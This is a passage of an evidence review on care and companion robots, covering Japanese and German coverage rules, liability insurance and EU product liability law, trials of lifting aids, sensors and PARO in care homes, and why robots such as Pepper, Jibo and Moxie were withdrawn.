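The panel rejected other products for reasons that had little to do with danger. It turned down a powered glove that strengthens a weak grip because users needed an occupational therapist and the glove was really for rehabilitation. In March 2024, MHLW reported that the panel had also rejected a machine that dispenses medicine to people with dementia at the right time. The panel wanted a clearer account of which people and drugs the machine suited, whether health professionals had to be involved, and how it differed from products for the general public.

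The first requirement has also become stricter. In 2021, a product had to either promote independence or reduce the carer's work. By March 2025, it had to do both. This change counted against a device for washing people in bed, which the panel rejected in November 2025. According to MHLW's report, the device eased carers' work, but its maker hadn't proved that it made users more independent. The panel suggested that care companies could pay for it themselves if it saved them labour. It also noted that the device could be useful to other people, for example when a disaster cuts off the water supply.

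This requirement disadvantages robots that do tasks for a person. A very frail person may never become more independent, but a machine that spares their spouse from lifting them could still keep them out of a care home. The ministry is reasonably concerned about cost, since rental payments continue for years. But the rule can exclude a safe and useful machine because it helps the caregiver instead of making the person receiving care more independent.

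Makers consulted by the ministry also complained that the requirements were hard to interpret, that they didn't know how many people to test, and that they struggled to collect data in private homes. The ministry's guide recommends at least ten cases for a statistical test. The proposed revision would also require evidence that people in Japan already use the product at home, so a maker would have to sell or rent its robot to families, without insurance covering the cost, before it could qualify. That is manageable for a ¥50,000 sensor but much harder for a lifting robot.

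Germany's care insurance also has a list of approved aids, maintained by the national association of statutory health insurers. To have a product listed, its maker must prove that it works, is safe, meets quality requirements and, where necessary, has a medical benefit. A medical device's CE mark, which shows that it meets European rules, generally counts as proof that it works and is safe. German law lets the insurance pay for an aid that makes care easier, relieves the person's symptoms, *or* helps them live more independently. The Japanese washing device would have met that condition, though it might have failed others.

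Most of these Japanese decisions depended on the robot's purpose and benefit, as did Medicare's refusal to pay for the stair-climbing function of the iBOT wheelchair. A maker could therefore be refused coverage even if its robot was fully certified as safe.

### What liability insurers have asked for

The best-documented early case is the 2005 Aichi Expo, where service robots needed attendants and insurance to appear, even after a safety review, according to Kabe and colleagues. An attendant could stop a robot before it hit a child, and the insurance would pay if the attendant was too late. The account doesn't say what the insurers demanded, so the attendants may have been the organisers' idea.

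A robot maker can buy product liability insurance, which covers claims that a defect caused harm, and a care home can insure itself against claims that its staff were careless. But insurers generally keep their rules for accepting and pricing risks secret, so it is unclear whether an ISO 13482 certificate lowers the premium, or how often insurers have refused to cover a care robot.

New robots are difficult to insure because they lack past claims. Honda's trials of its walking aid, for example, couldn't rule out an injury rate as high as 1 in 1,370 uses. As an illustration, if each injury cost an insurer ¥10 million and a person used the device twice a week, that injury rate would mean an expected cost of about ¥760,000 per user per year. To rule out an expected cost above ¥1,000 per user per year, the insurer would need about 3 million uses without an injury.

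No maker could run a trial that large before launch. An insurer can still offer cover by limiting the payout, relying on experience with similar equipment, or insuring the maker's whole range of products together. A certificate may help the insurer judge whether the maker is careful, but it can't replace a record of claims.

Since November 2023, South Korea has allowed outdoor mobile robots that pass a safety certification to travel on pavements, and has required their operators to have insurance against injury and property damage. The insurance rule is aimed at machines such as delivery robots, which expose strangers to a risk they never agreed to. It doesn't require families to insure lifting aids used at home.

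Some insurers are also beginning to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. These might apply to a companion robot that uses a language model, for example if it gave someone dangerous advice about their medicine, but would not normally apply to a lifting aid with a fixed program. Each insurer decides whether to use the exclusions, so companion robots that use language models may still be insurable.

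Japan has also not settled who is liable when a robot injures a resident. An April 2026 government paper on AI and robotics, which MHLW included in its June slides, lists this among the unsolved problems and says officials need to work out which safety standards apply to which robots. ISO 13482 had not resolved either issue for the newest machines.

### How Europe's new liability law treats software

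The European Union has given insurers clearer liability rules to use when pricing risk. Its new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products.

Under both laws, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it runs inside the robot or on a remote server. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business, but a company that builds such software into a robot it sells is still liable for defects in the robot.

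A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, its cyber security, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. They must also consider the needs of the people it is meant for, so a lifting aid for frail residents has to be safe for them to use. If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts must consider any failure to do so, which means a bed sensor whose alarm didn't sound could be defective.

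The maker can remain liable after the sale. Suppose a software update to the lifting aid raises the force needed to trigger its protective stop, and the arm then crushes a hand. The maker can't escape liability by arguing that the machine was safe when it left the factory, because the maker controlled the update. The same applies if the maker fails to supply an update needed for safety. An insurer therefore has to consider how well the company will maintain its software, as well as the tested machine.

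A family could find it very hard to prove a software defect, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof to the maker. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. In especially complex cases, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

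ISO 13482 is voluntary, so ignoring it doesn't automatically trigger the presumption. A certificate also doesn't protect a maker whose robot turns out to be unsafe. The certificate's main value in court is likely to be the records behind it, because the maker can disclose a thorough risk assessment and test results.

The directive also covers psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised. A person who develops clinical depression because of a defective companion robot could in principle claim compensation, but someone who only feels lonely or deceived could not. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A small robot maker must therefore pay for insurance, or carry the risk itself, long after it has stopped selling the machine.

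## What did trials in care homes and private homes find?

In most trials of care robots, staff felt less strain, time savings were small and the benefit to residents was uncertain. Very few trials measured whether the robots caused or prevented accidents. Most trials lasted three months or less, and many relied on staff opinions. The most critical evidence comes from an anthropologist who stayed in one care home for much longer.

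### Three robots in one care home

James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents. The residents' average age was 89, and almost all of them had dementia or a serious physical disability. Wright first watched how staff worked without robots, then followed the introduction of a lifting machine called Hug, the robot seal PARO and a talking humanoid called Pepper. He had no comparison group and didn't time tasks or count injuries, so his work is evidence about usefulness and workload, not safety.

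Hug, a lifting robot, should have been popular with Sakura's staff. *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan* (Marshall, 2023) reports that 86% of them had back pain and that a resident who can't stand needs lifting eight times a day. With Hug, a carer moves the resident onto the robot's arm, presses a button to raise them, and wheels the machine to a bed, chair or toilet.

Staff rejected Hug almost immediately. In the *Tech Won't Save Us* podcast episode "Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care", Wright recalls staff saying that it looked frightening and that residents wouldn't like it. A few residents did find it uncomfortable, though others didn't mind. Staff also wanted to care for residents with their own hands. In *Relatives and Robots*, Wright told the anthropologist Jason Danely that one carer said the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage".

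Staff also had to fetch Hug for each lift and put it away afterwards, because a resident might trip over it or press the button if it were left in a corridor or bedroom. If, for illustration, this took two minutes per lift, a home with ten residents who each needed eight lifts a day would lose 2 hours 40 minutes of staff time daily.

Pepper led exercise sessions, but residents mostly didn't follow it. People at the back couldn't see the short robot properly or make out its high-pitched voice, so a carer had to stand beside it, copy its movements and repeat its words. Staff also had to explain to residents every day what Pepper was.

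Residents liked PARO for the first few days. Then one man found the zip under its fur and kept trying to take the skin off. A woman took the robot to bed with her, often cried while talking to it, and eventually refused to eat or sleep without it. Staff decided they had to limit and supervise its use, and often put it out of reach. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, argues from Wright's own descriptions of the residents that PARO may have done better than Wright and the staff thought. That is a fair challenge, since the woman clearly valued the robot. But her refusal to eat without it was dangerous, and a crash test would not have predicted it.

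Wright concludes that the robots gave carers more tasks, made their work less skilled and raised costs. The finding comes from a single home, whose staff may have been unusually attached to working by hand. They weren't against technology in general, since they already kept records on iPads and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners to do a job nobody wanted.

Wright interviewed managers and staff at several other homes that had bought care robots, as well as people from robot companies, and heard that the homes had largely stopped using them within a few months. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes* (Wong, Hung and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 33 publications on why care-home staff don't take up robots and found that the main barriers were technical complexity, doubts about usefulness, and lack of resources. If homes often stop using robots after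 a few months, a trial that ends after two or three months will make robots look more successful than they are.

### The same lifting robot with better results

Staff at other homes liked Hug much more. The think tank Japan Research Institute (2025) lists several trials of it in *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査*, an AMED-commissioned review of the evidence on care technology. In a 2017 trial run by a Yokohama rehabilitation organisation, 95% of 21 nursing-home staff felt that Hug reduced the burden of care, and 76% thought it helped prevent back pain.

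The City of Nagoya got weaker results in a 2020 trial with 33 staff at one type of care home. After three months, 18 said the work was easier on their bodies, but only nine said their back pain had lessened. The difference between the two trials may come partly from the questions, since it is easier for staff to agree that a lifting machine prevents back pain than to report that their own backs hurt less.

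Nagoya's 2022 trial also recorded fewer injuries to residents during transfers. This is rare evidence on safety, but the trial involved only two residents. Trials of wearable aids are similarly small. A Tokyo trial of the Muscle Suit Every, which supports the wearer's back, involved 16 staff, and two more of them were free of pain at the end than at the start.

None of these trials directly contradicts Wright. Hug may suit homes with wide corridors, convenient storage and a manager who gives staff time to practise. The trials also relied on questionnaires, which can miss the time staff spend fetching a machine.

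### Resyone in daily use

Panasonic's Resyone avoids the storage problem because the robot is the bed. Between July and December 2014, Panasonic followed 43 beds in 37 care homes for 12 weeks each, as 河上 reported for the company. The study mainly tested usefulness and workload through staff questionnaires, and it had no comparison group.

Before the Resyone bed arrived, more than half of the staff found transfers physically hard. Soon afterwards, about 80% found them easy. At the end of the trial, 70% to 80% said the bed was less of a burden than their old method, and nobody preferred the old method. Transfers had usually required two carers, but over time one was increasingly enough.

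These figures are impressive, but they come from Panasonic, which makes the bed. Before the bed arrived, 95 staff answered the question about physical strain, compared with 118 at the end, so Panasonic wasn't comparing exactly the same people. Only nine or ten residents gave their own opinion of the transfers. For the rest, Panasonic relied on what staff noticed.

Panasonic also timed transfers from bed to wheelchair in a test:

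| | Resyone | Mobile floor lift | Fixed lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 min 17 s | 3 min 6 s | 2 min 46 s |
| Steps in the procedure | 26 | 103 | 98 |
| Time the carer spent bent over by 20° or more | 32 s | 2 min 56 s | 2 min 13 s |

Resyone easily beat both lifts, but many Japanese homes lift people by hand. One home in Itami compared the two methods. Two carers took 1.5 minutes to transfer a resident by hand, or 3 minutes of staff time, while one carer took 2.5 minutes with Resyone. Over eight transfers a day, the bed would save about 4 minutes of staff time per resident. The bigger gain is probably that a carer doesn't have to find a colleague, which matters most when few staff are on duty. The same home had earlier given up on a lift because it took too much time and too many people.

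Some residents seem to have benefited a great deal. One home had stopped moving a 108-year-old woman into a wheelchair because lifting damaged her skin. With Resyone she got up for lunch and an afternoon snack, became more talkative and sang children's songs. This account comes from Panasonic, which naturally chose a success, but she probably couldn't have left her bed so often without some new way of moving her.

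### What the certificate left out

JQA had certified Resyone five months before these measurements began, yet some staff still felt uneasy about its safety when they ended. One carer worried that a resident with poor posture might fall over the low armrest. Another worried that a large man's arm would slip off the side while the chair was moving. The 2017 model had armrest covers, possibly in response to comments like these.

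A staff member at another home raised a different concern. Residents who slide sideways into a chair put far less weight on their bones than those who stand up with help, and the staff member thought these residents' trunks were becoming less flexible. Safer transfers can therefore still leave someone weaker after a year. Neither a 12-week questionnaire nor a safety certificate can show whether this happens.

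The certificate also did not cover how long a transfer takes, whether the home has room for the robot, or whether residents get up more often, so a robot could pass every test and still go mostly unused.

The safety evidence for Lio, a wheeled robot with an arm, covers only the tasks declared for it. Its Swiss maker, F&P Robotics, reported in 2020 that Lio was already working in several care facilities. The company relied on existing standards for robots that work beside people. It covered the robot in soft artificial leather, limited its speed and force, and made it detect collisions. This is a sensible safety case for carrying small objects and handing people drinks. It doesn't extend to washing, dressing or lifting someone, tasks that take up much of a carer's day and require the arm to press on a person's body on purpose.

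### How a large saving shrank in Kanagawa

Kanagawa Prefecture ran a more careful before-and-after study in 2024–25. A research company recruited the homes, helped them introduce the devices and collected the data. Analysts at Kanagawa University of Human Services (2025), who did not help collect the data, report the results in *令和６年度介護ロボット実用化促進事業委託における集計及び分析業務*. They compared about one month before the devices arrived with about six weeks afterwards. The study tested for changes in workload, stress and residents' wellbeing, but not in accidents.

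At first sight, monitoring sensors saved a lot of time:

| Average minutes recorded | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct care | 554.8 | 500.0 | −54.8 |
| Indirect work | 885.8 | 776.3 | −109.5 |
| Breaks | 365.8 | 433.0 | +67.2 |
| Total | 1,806.4 | 1,709.3 | −97.1 |

Direct and indirect work together fell by 164 minutes. But the total time recorded also fell by 97 minutes, perhaps because different people took part or worked shorter shifts. More than half of the apparent saving therefore reflects less recorded time rather than more break time.

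The analysts therefore looked only at staff who had answered both times and compared each person's earlier and later answers. By this method, direct care fell by just 4.4 minutes and indirect work by 9.2 minutes. Both changes were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. They also estimated that breaks grew by 30 minutes, but chance could easily explain that increase.

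The sensors may have changed what staff did more than how long they worked. In the adjusted figures, carers made fewer routine rounds and fewer visits to check on sleeping or restless residents, but more visits to help people out of bed or with the toilet. These changes would improve care if they were real, but none was statistically significant. Stress fell slightly but significantly, by 0.9 points on an 18-question scale.

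The other devices had modest results. Staff who used transfer aids rated their back pain at 2.2 on a five-point scale, down from 2.6, but their stress rose slightly. About 40% of 83 staff found it easier to ask for help when they had headsets. Residents who used communication robots scored one point higher on a wellbeing questionnaire, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Every home in the study had devices, so the analysts couldn't separate the devices' effect from that of anything else that changed that winter. They acknowledge this and warn that homes that volunteer may differ from the rest. The study is still useful because it shows how far a headline figure can fall when analysts compare the same people. The health ministry's trials behind the 2024 staffing rules had also found savings of minutes rather than hours.

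### PARO against a soft toy

Researchers have tested PARO more rigorously than most care robots. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 28 Australian care homes with 415 people who had dementia. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that the researchers randomly assigned whole homes to one of three groups. This avoids the awkwardness of giving a robot to some residents of a home but not others.

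One group had PARO, a robotic seal, for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. A second group had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and a third had their usual care. The switched-off seal makes this a demanding test because any soft object may comfort someone with dementia, but a robot that costs about $6,000 ought to do better than a toy.

PARO gave people more pleasure than usual care did, and they looked less agitated on video. But a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. Compared with the toy, PARO was better only at engaging people, who looked at it and talked to it more. Hung and colleagues later wrote that PARO modestly reduced behavioural symptoms compared with the toy, which is a stronger claim than the trial's own conclusion.

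The trial also measured movement with armbands. According to *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a review of companion robots, step counts fell more with PARO, both day and night. Fewer steps at night probably mean better rest, but a frail person who walks less during the day may lose strength.

Smaller studies are usually more favourable. Of the 29 publications that Hung and colleagues reviewed, 24 reported positive results from quantitative tests, but most of the studies were small and exploratory. Journals and researchers tend to prefer positive results, so this total probably overstates the robot's benefits. In one study, one person in ten refused to interact with PARO. In a British hospital, PARO stayed within cleanliness limits over nine months, but staff found the cleaning long and tiresome.

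A recent Japanese trial tested whether PARO could help without taking up much staff time. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned six group homes to one-hour sessions either once or three times a week. Staff put PARO on a table, invited residents to play with it, and took it away at the end. They stepped in only if a resident needed help reaching it or didn't share it.

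After a month, the researchers analysed results for 85 residents. On a 60-point scale, caregiver burden fell by 3.3 points more in the homes with three sessions. The severity of residents' symptoms didn't differ significantly. The team reported no harm, although they had excluded anyone who seemed to dislike the robot.

The result on burden is weaker than it looks. "Burden" here means how distressing staff find each resident's symptoms, not how many minutes they work. The staff who gave the scores knew how often residents had sessions with PARO. With only six homes, one unusual home could have a large effect, and the homes with three sessions had much lower burden scores from the start. The pandemic ended the trial early, with 92 of the planned 147 participants. The researchers blame this for the unclear result on symptoms, but it's also possible that extra sessions have little effect. Since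 every home had PARO, the trial can't show whether using the robot is better than not using it. One author works at AIST, the institute that developed PARO.

### Robots in private homes

The evidence from private homes is thinner, and much of it comes from the organisations that make the robots or give them out. ElliQ is a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics that starts conversations, suggests activities and gives reminders. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it to more than 800 older people in 2022. A year later, the agency announced a 95% reduction in loneliness and said people used the device more than 30 times a day, six days a week.

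The usage figure is fairly convincing, because people don't keep talking to a machine they hate. The loneliness figure is much less convincing. It is probably the share of users who said they felt less lonely, which doesn't show by how much. There was no comparison group, and both the agency and the company wanted the programme to succeed. People who accept a talking robot may also be more open to it than others.

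Hyodol, a South Korean doll that speaks like a grandchild, reminds people to eat and take their medicine. It can also alert a welfare worker if its owner doesn't move for a long time. Local governments have given thousands of these dolls to older people who live alone. Korean researchers have reported lower depression scores among users. But users also get visits from the people who deliver and check on the dolls, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the doll itself.

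These programmes tested whether the robots were useful, but not whether they were safe. A safety trial of a companion robot would have to check for distress, dependence, bad advice and missed emergencies. Researchers could give half of the applicants the robot immediately and the rest six months later, and record these harms in both groups. Agencies that hand out robots in batches could do this quite cheaply.

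The Japan Research Institute found no tests of whether monitoring devices in private homes helped the people who lived there or their carers. Many of these devices adapt technology from care homes, and only some of that technology had been tested there. The institute did find a 2022 project in the town of Toin that used household electricity data to detect frailty. The organisers reported that 39% of participants became healthier over the year, but the project also included home visits, which could explain the improvement.

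### How strong is the evidence for each type of device?

AMED's review, which the Japan Research Institute completed in February 2025, covers 18 categories of care technology. These are its findings for the devices most relevant here:

| Device | Effect on staff | Effect on users | Effect on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in care homes | Less time on rounds and less strain | Quality of life the same or slightly better | Fewer at some homes in one project |
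| Sensors in private homes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Communication robots | Less strain, measured in different ways | Better mood in short trials | Not assessed |
| Transfer aids | Less strain and back pain, from questionnaires | Comments about more time out of bed | Falls not tested |
| Mobility aids | Not assessed | Some gains, based on few cases | Falls not tested |
| Bathing aids | Favourable comments | Favourable comments | Not assessed |

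The evidence is by far the best for sensors in care homes. The health ministry tested them in 155 homes between 2020 and 2023 and consistently found that they saved staff time. But it took its final measurements only two or three months after installation. Nobody had tested whether sensors helped homes keep staff or fill beds, even though managers might buy them for those reasons.

The gaps in the last column are more worrying. Transfer and mobility aids are the machines most likely to drop someone or knock them over, yet the review found no tests of whether they changed the rate of falls. RT.Works' walking aid was certified to ISO 13482, and a trial across 54 facilities reported better quality of life, but the aid's effect on falls was still unknown. This gap is harder to excuse because Lee and colleagues found more falls in homes with mobility robots.

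Sensors carry a less obvious risk when homes rely on them to make fewer rounds. Staff at one home told the Japan Research Institute that the average time to discover a fall or other problem had dropped from 23.6 minutes to 3.2. Another home had cut its night rounds from once an hour to once every two hours. If a person falls at a random time and the alarm fails, they would wait 30 minutes on average with hourly rounds, but an hour with two-hourly rounds. The home is still safer overall if the alarm nearly always works, so a trial would need to count missed alarms to show whether the change was worthwhile.

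The Japan Research Institute assumed that better evidence would persuade more homes to buy care technology. It gave low priority to transfer aids, mobility aids and communication robots because surveys of care providers showed relatively little demand for them. It judged that proof of benefit was unlikely to increase sales of these machines much.

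## Which robots were withdrawn, and why?

Makers that withdrew well-known companion robots mostly did so because of weak sales or lack of money. Neither the companies below nor the news coverage blamed a safety fault or a failed certification. However, most of these robots were small machines that talked or kept someone company, so their withdrawal is weak evidence of how safety rules affect machines that lift people.

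| Robot | Launch | End | Units | Maker's reason | Reason others reported | Role of safety or certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aibo, first line | 1999 | 2006 | Over 150,000 sold | Unclear | Tough business conditions | None reported |
| RIBA, RIBA-II and Robear | Unveiled 2009, 2011 and 2015 | Research centre closed March 2015 | Prototypes only | A product must be simpler and cheaper | RIBA had "functional limitations" | None reported |
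| Pepper | Unveiled 2014 | Production stopped 2020 | 27,000 made | Too much unsold stock | Weak demand, few uses | None reported, but frequent breakdowns |
| Jibo | 2017 | Company closed 2018 | Unknown | Unclear | Cheaper rivals did as much | None reported |
| aibo, second line (Japan only) | 2018 | Sony announced end of sales July 2026 | 20,000 in first six months, total undisclosed | A business "review" | None | None reported |
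| Moxie | 2020 | Servers closed January 2025 | Tens of thousands of US families reached | Funding round failed | Same | None reported |
| Astro, home version | 2021 | Still supported | A few thousand shipped | Not withdrawn | Not withdrawn | Navigation problems slowed its release |
| Astro for Business | November 2023 | September 2024 | Undisclosed | Focus on home robots | None | None reported |

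A safety fault can also lead to a recall without the product being withdrawn. The iBOT stair-climbing wheelchair, for example, stayed on sale for years after its first recall. Withdrawal announcements are therefore a poor guide to how many faults a robot had.

### RIKEN's lifting robots were never products

Unlike the other robots in the table, RIBA, RIBA-II and Robear never went on sale. The Japanese research institute RIKEN developed them with a rubber manufacturer to lift people in two padded arms. RIBA could move someone weighing up to 61 kg from a bed to a wheelchair, according to RIKEN's *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009). RIBA-II could lift up to 80 kg and pick someone up from bedding on the floor, according to RIKEN's *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011).

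Robear, the last of the three, weighed 140 kg, 90 kg less than RIBA-II. RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015) describes joints that yield when pushed and rubber sensors that detect the person's body. It also states that no robot had yet been deployed in care facilities to move people from bed to wheelchair. That was true only of robots with arms, since 37 care homes had tried Panasonic's Resyone bed the year before. RIKEN's research centre closed about five weeks after the announcement, and the note RIKEN later added gives no reason.

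RIKEN hadn't planned to sell Robear. Project leader Toshiharu Mukai said in *Japan's teddy bear nurse robot gets a softer touch* (Hornyak, 2015) that a commercial robot should have only two or three motors and cost less than ¥50,000. Robear had 27 axes of motion, and even the much simpler Resyone Plus cost 18 times Mukai's target price. The first RIBA had failed to become a product because of "functional limitations", according to *Next Generation Care-Giving Robot Developed* (HospiMedica, 2011).

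Some of Robear's complexity was for safety, since its sensors and yielding joints kept the lift gentle. The need to avoid hurting people may therefore have helped make robots like this too expensive to sell. But, as with Panasonic's early lifting machine, that need would exist even without a safety standard.

### Pepper: a robot with too little to do

In 2014 the Japanese telecoms and investment group SoftBank unveiled Pepper, a humanoid robot that had a tablet on its chest and could make simple conversation and sing while gesturing. Aldebaran, a French company that SoftBank had bought in 2012, designed it. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, expected personal robots to become everyday companions.

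Pepper cost ¥198,000 plus ¥14,800 a month, or ¥730,800 over three years. Few households could afford that, and SoftBank soon turned to businesses. Pepper was easier to use in shops and restaurants because staff could program it for a fixed task such as greeting customers. SoftBank also put many units in its own phone shops, which increased early sales. Some customers returned their robots when the lease ended.

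In June 2021, Nussey reported in the Reuters article *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production* that SoftBank had stopped making Pepper the previous year, after only 27,000 units. In a later article, Nussey cited internal documents showing that sales had fallen below 100 in some months and that fewer than 2,000 robots were left, which is less than 20 months' supply at 100 sales a month.

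A SoftBank spokeswoman said that the halt was temporary, that unsold robots had piled up, and that a rental business doesn't need many new units, ABS-CBN News reported. The surplus is consistent with Reuters' account of weak demand. SoftBank also disputed the minutes of an internal meeting, which gave 2023 as the latest date for ending new sales.

Pepper's main problem was that it wasn't very useful. Morten Paulsen, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, told Nussey that an iPad could do nearly everything Pepper did. Even its exercise sessions in Wright's care home had needed a carer's help. SoftBank promoted Pepper mainly on its "emotion engine", but engineers found that the engine switched between states too quickly and unnaturally, according to Fortune (2021). Disagreements between the French engineers and managers in Tokyo also slowed improvements, and two of Nussey's sources said the robot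 often broke down.

Safety work probably didn't make Pepper too expensive. If SoftBank had spent ¥500 million on it, a deliberately high guess, the cost spread over 27,000 robots would have been about ¥18,500 each, or 2.5% of what a family would pay over three years.

By 2021 Pepper had some problems relevant to safety. One source told Nussey that the batteries were decaying and that the tablets ran an old operating system without the latest security updates. But these problems came from the product's age, and SoftBank had already stopped making it.

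### Sony and Amazon cut back

Sony's robot dog, aibo, was far more popular. Sony sold more than 150,000 of the first line, according to AFP (2026), but ended it in 2006. Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on aibo at Sony, suggested in an interview with Bartneck (2020), *Why do all social robots fail in the market?*, that one reason was that Sony compared aibo's sales with those of products like the PlayStation. Computers and cameras were also getting cheaper as phone makers bought them in huge numbers, but good motors weren't. Mukai's wish for a lifting robot with only two or three motors fits the explanation about motors.

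Sony, which brought aibo back in 2018, announced on 2 July 2026 that it would stop selling the robot dog in Japan once stocks ran out, as part of a "review" of its business. It will keep selling aibo in the United States and will continue to offer parts and repairs, according to Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026). AFP reports that the online plans that store each dog's memories will also continue.

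Amazon has never withdrawn the home version of Astro, a wheeled robot that can recognise faces, carry small items and patrol the house, but it hasn't sold many. International Business Times' *Amazon's $1,450 Home Robot Never Really Took Off* (2026) cites a CNBC report that only a few thousand customers received one. *Amazon says a wide release of its Astro home robot is finally 'in sight'* (Gurman and Day, 2022) reports that Amazon was still fixing Astro's ability to map and navigate homes a year after the launch.

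The business version, a security robot for small firms, lasted less than a year. It cost at least $2,350, plus up to $179 a month for subscriptions. Amazon told customers that every unit would stop working on 25 September 2024 and encouraged them to recycle the machines. The technology news site GeekWire reports that customers got a full refund, a $300 credit and a refund for the unused part of their subscriptions.

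### Moxie: the company closed and the robot stopped

Customers of smaller companies have fared much worse. Jibo was a tabletop robot created by Cynthia Breazeal, a robotics professor at MIT. Its maker raised more than $3 million from the public in 2014, and then at least $60 million from investors. By the time the robot shipped in 2017, at $899, smart speakers could do most of the same things for much less. The company closed in 2018. The following March, *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019) described a farewell message that the robot delivered to its owners as its servers were about to shut down.

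Moxie was a robot about a foot tall, meant to help children practise skills such as taking turns and managing their emotions. In December 2024 its American maker, Embodied, announced that it was shutting down and that every Moxie would probably stop working within days. Each robot had cost $799, and Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that Embodied offered no refunds.

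Embodied's *Closing FAQs* attributes the company's closure to an investor who pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. All warranties and repairs would end. People who had bought a Moxie robot in the previous 30 days might get refunds, but only if somebody bought the company or its assets. Families still paying in instalments had to contact their lender. Embodied described even this short warning as a courtesy, because its terms of service let it end the service at any time without notice.

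The notice also said that Moxie couldn't work without the company's remote servers. After an outcry from owners, though, some former engineers produced OpenMoxie, software that lets a family run a small server on its own computer. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* explains that it keeps features such as reading activities and daily missions. But owners had to install an update before the company's servers closed on 30 January 2025. Families that missed the message or couldn't follow the technical instructions were left with a robot that no longer worked.

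### Why physical tests miss this failure

A robot like Moxie can pass every physical test and still become useless:

1. Before sale, testers check the machine itself. They may look for hot batteries, gaps that trap fingers, and a tendency to tip over.
2. At home, the child speaks to the robot. Moxie used a large language model, an AI system that generates text, to hold a conversation. The model ran on remote servers, as Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* explains.
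3. The company has to pay for those servers for as long as people use the robot, even if the customer paid only once.
4. When the money runs out, the servers close and the robot gets no replies.
5. The robot's body hasn't changed. The battery, casing and motors would still pass the tests from step 1.

As an illustration, if conversations cost $5 per robot per month to run, 20,000 robots would cost the company $1.2 million a year. It would need subscriptions or new customers to keep its promise to existing customers.

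A companion robot that has stopped working counts as safe under ISO 13482's definition of a safe state. That definition suits a lifting arm but not a device that someone relies on to raise an alarm. If the Hyodol doll's alert service closed without warning, a person who fell could lie on the floor for hours because everyone assumed the service was still running.

Testers could easily check what a robot does without the internet by unplugging the router, but they can't test whether its maker will still be in business in three years.

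### How bad is it to lose a companion robot?

Owners of withdrawn robots lose their money and the robot's functions, and some also grieve. WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'* describes a Jibo owner who had found the robot annoying and was thinking of moving it to the guest room. She said her heart broke when she heard that its servers would be shut down.

There is still little research on this. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who watched an industrial robot being turned off tended to link its final movement with death, even though it didn't look like a person or a pet. The researchers measured reactions immediately afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether the feeling lasted.

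Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children upset about losing Moxie, then asked who was responsible. People most often named the company, but many also named parents, developers or the government. Participants commonly suggested making basic functions work offline. They were almost evenly split on whether a company should have to keep the service going. Opponents pointed out that a bankrupt company can't pay for servers, and some thought prolonging children's attachment to the robot would be unhealthy.

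The researchers had picked clips of distressed children, so the study doesn't show how many children were upset, or for how long. Most may have moved on within a week. The risk is probably greater for people with dementia, who may not understand or remember why the robot has stopped working. An abrupt shutdown could have been dangerous for the woman in Wright's care home who came to depend on PARO.

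Losing a robot's service harms its owner, though usually less than a broken hip would. Service can also end for every owner on the same day, whereas a mechanical fault may injure only a few people.

### No safety withdrawals doesn't mean safety rules didn't matter

Safety rules probably made little difference for Pepper, but the table doesn't show that the same is true of care robots in general.

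A company that admits a safety fault may face lawsuits, so it has good reason to say instead that it is focusing on other products. Safety problems can also be described as other kinds of problems. Amazon's trouble with navigation may have been only a nuisance, but a robot that misjudges a room can also trip someone. If a startup runs out of cash after spending an extra year on testing, people are likely to blame its failure to raise money.

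Jibo, Moxie and aibo didn't lift, carry or physically support anyone, so they never had to pass the hardest safety tests. We can't tell from their failures whether those tests would have stopped a robot that did those things.

The largest gap in the record is robots that never went on sale. Suppose companies start 100 robot projects, and safety demands end 30 of them before launch. The other 70 go on sale, and 50 of those are later withdrawn because too few people buy them. A table of withdrawals would list the 50 commercial failures but none of the 30 projects ended by safety demands. Any list of withdrawn products has this bias, which statisticians call survivorship bias.

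A few of the missing robots are known. Safety worries were one reason Panasonic dropped its machine that carried people in its arms. They also kept several robots with arms out of Japan's robot safety project. Both examples involve physical contact, unlike most of the robots in the table.

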